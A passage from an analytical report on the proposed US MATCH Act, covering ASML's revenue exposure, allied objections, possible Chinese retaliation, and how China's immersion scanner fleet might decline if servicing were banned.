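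The original bill would have cost the American companies more, because it presumed that many of their less specialized machines belonged under the countrywide ban. The House committee removed that presumption. It also added a clause against using the act to impose controls on American companies unless allied governments match them in practice. That should protect Applied and Lam from a repeat of 2022, when American rules took effect before Dutch and Japanese ones.

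Companies under the same rules can still have different interests. Any US company that now has a license to supply one of SMIC's older fabs could lose that business under the act. China might also retaliate against American suppliers first.

### How much could ASML lose?

| Estimate | Source | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $9 billion in sales at risk | Het Financieele Dagblad, a Dutch business newspaper | October 2026 |
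| Revenue about 10% below projections in 2028 | JPMorgan | November 2026 |
| Earnings per share about 12% lower | JPMorgan | November 2026 |
| Up to half of service revenue from existing immersion scanners, in the worst case | JPMorgan | November 2026 |

IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) repeats the newspaper's figure. The JPMorgan estimates come from Pascoe's *JP Morgan analysts say US law will cut ASML revenue by 10%* (2026), and Nieuws.nl's *Analisten* (2026) gives the year for the revenue estimate.

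The $9 billion figure is best read as a ceiling because it is close to everything ASML expects to sell in China in 2026, including dry scanners and work for foreign-owned fabs, much of which even the original bill would have allowed. JPMorgan's 10% seems more realistic. China should provide about 20% of ASML's sales in 2026, so if that share held until 2028, a 10% drop would mean losing about half its Chinese business. Earnings would fall further than revenue because ASML couldn't cut all its costs as fast as its sales fell.

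On December 9, ASML said the bill's effects would depend heavily on coordination with the governments involved and on the rules for implementing it, according to trend.at's *ASML besorgt über Verschärfung der US-Exportkontrollen* (2026). It also said it was sharing its concerns with the authorities. Its shares were down more than 3% around midday, a fairly small drop that may mean investors had already allowed for the bill or doubted it would take full effect.

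### Dutch and Japanese objections

The Dutch government formally rejected the act in November, citing sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government called the act's reach over ASML's sales to China unacceptable between partners. By early December, the government was sending its trade minister to Washington, according to the German-language investor article *Politik schlägt Alarm* (2026).

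The Dutch have a strong argument that the act would limit their power to decide which exports to approve. The Netherlands already reviews export applications for most immersion scanners case by case. The act would let it keep its own laws only if they had "the same practical effect" as the American ones. Dutch officials could still review applications, but approving a scanner for a Chinese carmaker's chip supplier would put the Netherlands back under American controls.

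The sovereignty argument doesn't address the concern that Chinese fabs might divert scanners to advanced production after buying them. A government that wants to keep deciding case by case would be more persuasive if it could show how it tracks the machines.

Japan would have to change its approach more than the Netherlands would. Japan's controls depend mainly on a machine's specifications, while the act would require Japan to block the sale of even an ordinary etcher if the buyer makes advanced chips. CISTEC, the Japanese export control center, praised the Japanese government in 2023 for avoiding such a rule. Tokyo Electron could also lose more sales of ordinary equipment to advanced fabs than ASML could.

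The Dutch and Japanese governments have limited means to resist because their companies depend on American components and can't easily ignore a US ban. But Washington needs their help, since their officials can inspect shipments and company records that BIS can't. Controls that allies resent would probably be harder to enforce than ones they had agreed to.

### How China might retaliate

In July, Beijing denounced the plan to add the three chip bills to the defense bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). As of December 9, it does not appear to have announced any specific retaliation against the MATCH Act.

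China could respond with controls like the worldwide ones it announced on rare earths in October 2025 and suspended weeks later in a truce with Washington. Rare earths go into the magnets in electric motors, including those that move wafers inside chipmaking machines, so a long interruption in supply could hurt toolmakers as well as carmakers.

Washington and Beijing would find the MATCH Act harder to trade away than the affiliates rule. As part of their truce, BIS suspended that rule, now until January 10, 2027, just by publishing a notice. It couldn't suspend a deadline set by Congress beyond the extension the act allows. If Congress passes the act in December, the two governments will have to settle the truce just as the countdown to the allies' deadline begins. Beijing would then have several months to pressure the Netherlands and Japan, whose decisions would determine whether Washington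 had to act alone.

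## What would happen to China's scanners if servicing stopped?

Chinese fabs already have several hundred immersion scanners, which could run for decades with regular maintenance. A ban on servicing would affect these machines, while a ban on sales alone would not. Without ASML's parts and engineers, the scanners would probably lose accuracy first, then spend more time idle, and finally break down one by one. Experts disagree about how long this would take.

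### What keeps a scanner running

*Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, says that ASML and Tokyo Electron station full-time staff at fabs to calibrate machines, swap parts and prevent faults. The American Enterprise Institute says that immersion scanners also need specialized maintenance about every six months. At that rate, 350 scanners would need this maintenance about 700 times a year, or about twice a day.

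ASML has around 10,000 customer support employees worldwide. First-line engineers work on the machines day to day, and second-line engineers help with harder problems.

| What the scanner needs | Who supplies it now | Could China replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Routine calibration and cleaning | ASML's local engineers and the fab's own staff | Mostly |
| Laser gas and laser modules | Cymer, Gigaphoton | Perhaps, from Beijing RSLaser |
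| Ordinary pumps, seals and electronics | ASML and its suppliers | Often, from unauthorized suppliers |
| Stage parts and position sensors | ASML and its suppliers | With difficulty |
| Lenses | Zeiss, through ASML | Only from other machines or the second-hand market |
| Control software and diagnostics | ASML | Only by breaking into or rewriting ASML's software |

The last column is a judgment based on what is publicly known about Chinese suppliers. Even a laser, which has rival makers, is not simple to replace. The replacement must emit a narrow range of wavelengths, because a lens bends each wavelength slightly differently and too wide a range blurs the pattern.

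### How a scanner would decline

There appears to be no public record of a modern immersion scanner running for years without its maker's support, but how the machine works suggests the order in which it would decline.

Overlay would worsen first because it depends on frequent correction. Heat, dirt and wear shift the wafer by tiny amounts. A fab's own engineers can correct a simple shift with software. They would have more trouble if the table that holds the wafer wore unevenly, because they would need a new part.

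As a rule of thumb, overlay error can be about 30% of the feature size, so a layer with 16-nanometer wires tolerates about 5 nanometers of error, and one with 45-nanometer wires tolerates about 13. If a scanner's overlay error grew from 2.5 nanometers to 6, the fab could no longer use it for the finer wires but could still print the coarser ones. China would therefore lose advanced chip production well before its scanners became unusable.

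Uptime would fall next, because faults would take longer to diagnose and parts would take longer to find. If it fell from 95% to 75% across 350 scanners, China would lose the output of about 74 well-maintained machines.

Eventually some scanners would need a part that nobody in China could make. The fab could then take it from another broken scanner. Suppose 10% of working scanners break down this way each year, and each stripped scanner provides parts to repair four others.

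| Years without service | Scanners working if fabs can't reuse parts | Scanners working if fabs strip broken machines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 350 | 350 |
| 1 | 315 | 343 |
| 3 | 255 | 329 |
| 5 | 207 | 316 |

The 10% is invented, and the real rate would rise as the machines aged. But the example shows how much reusing parts could slow the decline.

Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* warned that advanced scanners might stop working within a year. ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect the same of all the affected machines, though it doubts that Chinese fabs would halt. For every scanner to stop within a year, nearly all would have to develop a fault that China couldn't repair. That seems unlikely, especially since roughly 90 are probably machines that ASML sold in 2024. If a scanner depends on a software key, it could stop much sooner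 when the key expires.

Under the House committee's version of the MATCH Act, fabs could also stock up on parts for months before the controls began.

### What ASML may still do in China

The Dutch government requires a license to provide spare parts and software updates for scanners under its export controls, including those ASML sold before the controls existed, the Taipei Times reported in September 2024.

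The U.S. has wanted the Dutch to restrict servicing further since at least the spring of 2024. *The U.S. reportedly wants the Netherlands to stop fixing advanced chipmaking tools* (Lim, 2024) describes a visit by the head of BIS to press for an end to servicing. That August, Bloomberg reported (in an article reposted on SemiWiki) that the Dutch would probably let some service licenses expire at the end of the year. The plan was thought to cover ASML's best immersion scanners, according to *ASML faces more restrictions in China* (van Gerven, 2024). But in September the Dutch foreign ministry indicated that it wasn't planning further limits on servicing, and ASML was still repairing machines in China in April 2026.

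ASML can do basic maintenance but not upgrades that significantly improve a scanner's performance, according to Tom's Hardware. ChinaTalk says ASML's engineers still service scanners in fabs known to make advanced chips. Applied Materials, Lam and KLA are not allowed to service their machines in such fabs, and ASML's American employees need a US license to help there.

BIS has considered acting without the Dutch. Fudzilla reports that the agency examined how much support ASML gives Chinese customers and prepared tougher rules, but that the trade truce with Beijing left those plans in doubt. *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* (Chiu, 2026) argues that existing US export rules already give Washington a way to respond. The MATCH Act would require a license for servicing, but its final terms are still unclear.

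### How many scanners are there?

The pseudonymous lithography engineer @lithos_graphein estimates that 350 advanced scanners are operating in China. *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (Shilov, 2026) gives nearly the same figure, apparently including 270 ASML scanners that can make 7-nanometer chips. Shilov's figure seems to come from the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, which WinFuture's article on the stockpile, *Großeinkauf* (2026), lists among its subjects. The two estimates may not be independent.

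A much larger figure, about 1,400, covers all of ASML's machines in China, apparently including dry scanners and measuring machines. It appears to come from ASML's management in China in late 2023. If so, it is out of date, because Chinese customers bought roughly 250 more scanners in 2024 alone. The 250 is an estimate based on ASML's worldwide shipments and the House Select Committee's figures for China's share.

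Another circulating figure, 600 ASML DUV tools installed in China by 2025, is wrong. Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025 (Updated)* (2023) corrected its headline after ASML explained that 600 was its target for yearly production capacity worldwide.

A service ban that followed the Dutch licensing rules would mainly affect the 350 or so immersion scanners. Chinese fabs could still get their dry scanners serviced.

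### The case for a service ban

Supporters point out that a sales ban can't reduce what China makes with the scanners it already has. The American Enterprise Institute warns that the fleet could keep running indefinitely if servicing continues. McGuire (2025) testified to a House committee that allied parts and servicing help advanced Chinese fabs maintain their foreign machines.

If uptime fell by 20 points, as in the example, China would lose the output of 74 scanners, not far short of the 90 it bought from ASML in 2024. Chinese toolmakers couldn't replace that output soon. Data Center Dynamics said in 2024 that SMIC and Huawei would be unable to produce cutting-edge chips if servicing ended. That could be true for the finest layers if overlay deteriorated quickly, but fabs would probably use their best-maintained scanners for those layers and the rest for other layers.

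The American Enterprise Institute wants the ban to depend on a scanner's specifications, regardless of who owns it. Otherwise a company could have its scanners serviced at a fab that makes older chips, then move the scanners or their parts to an advanced fab.

Supporters also say a ban would be fairer to American toolmakers, which have already given up this business. ChinaTalk says servicing in China brings in as much as 25% of an allied company's income. That is surely too high for ASML, because service and upgrades for customers worldwide make up less than 30% of its sales.

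### What happened when American engineers left

A partial precedent came in October 2022, when BIS began requiring US persons to get licenses for work at advanced Chinese fabs. Applied Materials, Lam and KLA withdrew engineers from fabs including YMTC's, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China.

China's advanced fabs kept running after they lost some suppliers' engineers. SMIC went on to develop its N+3 process, and YMTC is now planning a fourth fab.

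What happened after the Americans left is a weaker guide to scanners, because ASML and Tokyo Electron continued to service their machines. A fab with a broken Lam etcher could also buy another from AMEC or Tokyo Electron, but a fab that lost ASML's support would have no comparable scanner to buy. According to ChinaTalk, losing the scanners altogether could end advanced chipmaking in China for some years.

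China would at least keep most of the people who repair its scanners. According to ChinaTalk, ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their field engineers in China locally, and some work for subcontractors. Chinese fabs could offer them higher salaries to stay. The engineers ASML flies in from the Netherlands for specialized work would be harder to replace.

### The case against

The engineer @lithos_graphein argued in November 2026 that a service ban would help China build its own scanners. Once ASML left, the Chinese toolmaker Aishengna could take over a fleet worth more than $25 billion, or about $70 million a machine, and study the machines part by part. It could also collect operating data that even the fabs can't see and that ASML uses to improve its designs. With that data, the engineer says, a Chinese company could build the scanners that the Netherlands now withholds, making export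 controls "irrelevant."

ASML shares part of this concern, though it also has sales to protect. Zhang reports that its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology.

Chinese engineers can already take ASML scanners apart, and some are doing so for the EUV project in Shenzhen. TrendForce relays a report that they damaged an older ASML machine during disassembly. A ban on servicing would give fabs more reason to allow disassembly. Today a fab that lets a competitor dismantle a scanner loses a valuable machine and risks its relationship with ASML. After a ban, it would have no relationship to lose, and it would need someone to copy the parts.

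Aishengna would also gain paying customers. If fabs spent 4% of the fleet's value on maintenance each year, they would spend $1 billion, and James puts the company's registered capital at about the same amount. The 4% is an assumption, but even 2% would bring in a large income for a company that planned to deliver about five scanners in 2026. Its engineers would also learn which parts wear out and why, experience that ASML spent decades acquiring.

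### Would parts and data be enough?

A part is easier to copy when you can tell how it works from its shape and material. Chinese suppliers could probably reproduce many seals, pumps and brackets. A lens is harder to copy because measuring its surface doesn't show how Zeiss polished the glass so accurately or checked the result. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) also stresses the limits of copying EUV machines.

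The data could help more with overlay. Records from hundreds of scanners would show how errors change with temperature, speed and age, and Aishengna could use them to correct its own machines. But it would first have to get into ASML's software and work out what each measurement means. Corrections for an ASML stage might also be useless on a stage with a different design.

Even a good scanner might not sell. The engineer considers Nikon's immersion machines as good as ASML's, but Nikon lacks customers for them. A service ban would make Chinese fabs more willing to accept an alternative to ASML, so Aishengna could gain customers.

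Chiu disagrees about timing and says that continued servicing speeds up China's progress on its own scanners. One plausible reason is that a fab with reliable ASML machines can risk some wafers testing an unreliable Chinese one. If half its scanners were out of order, the fab would have fewer wafers for experiments but a stronger reason to make the Chinese machine work.

The choice of whether to ban servicing depends heavily on how soon China would build good immersion scanners anyway. The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade* reports that UBS places China roughly where ASML was in 2004. If UBS is still right that Chinese immersion scanners will reach high-volume production within two to five years, a service ban would reduce China's output during those years and give China little that it wouldn't soon have. If the engineer is right that China is much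 further behind, the West loses less by waiting, and handing over the fleet is a bigger risk.

Governments could compromise by stopping service only at advanced fabs and letting ASML maintain scanners elsewhere. This would do less harm to makers of ordinary chips. But according to Fudzilla, China's newest production lines use the NXT:2050i and 2100i, models with improved stages that ASML can no longer sell there. If those lines make advanced chips, ASML would stop servicing the machines that Chinese toolmakers would most like to copy.
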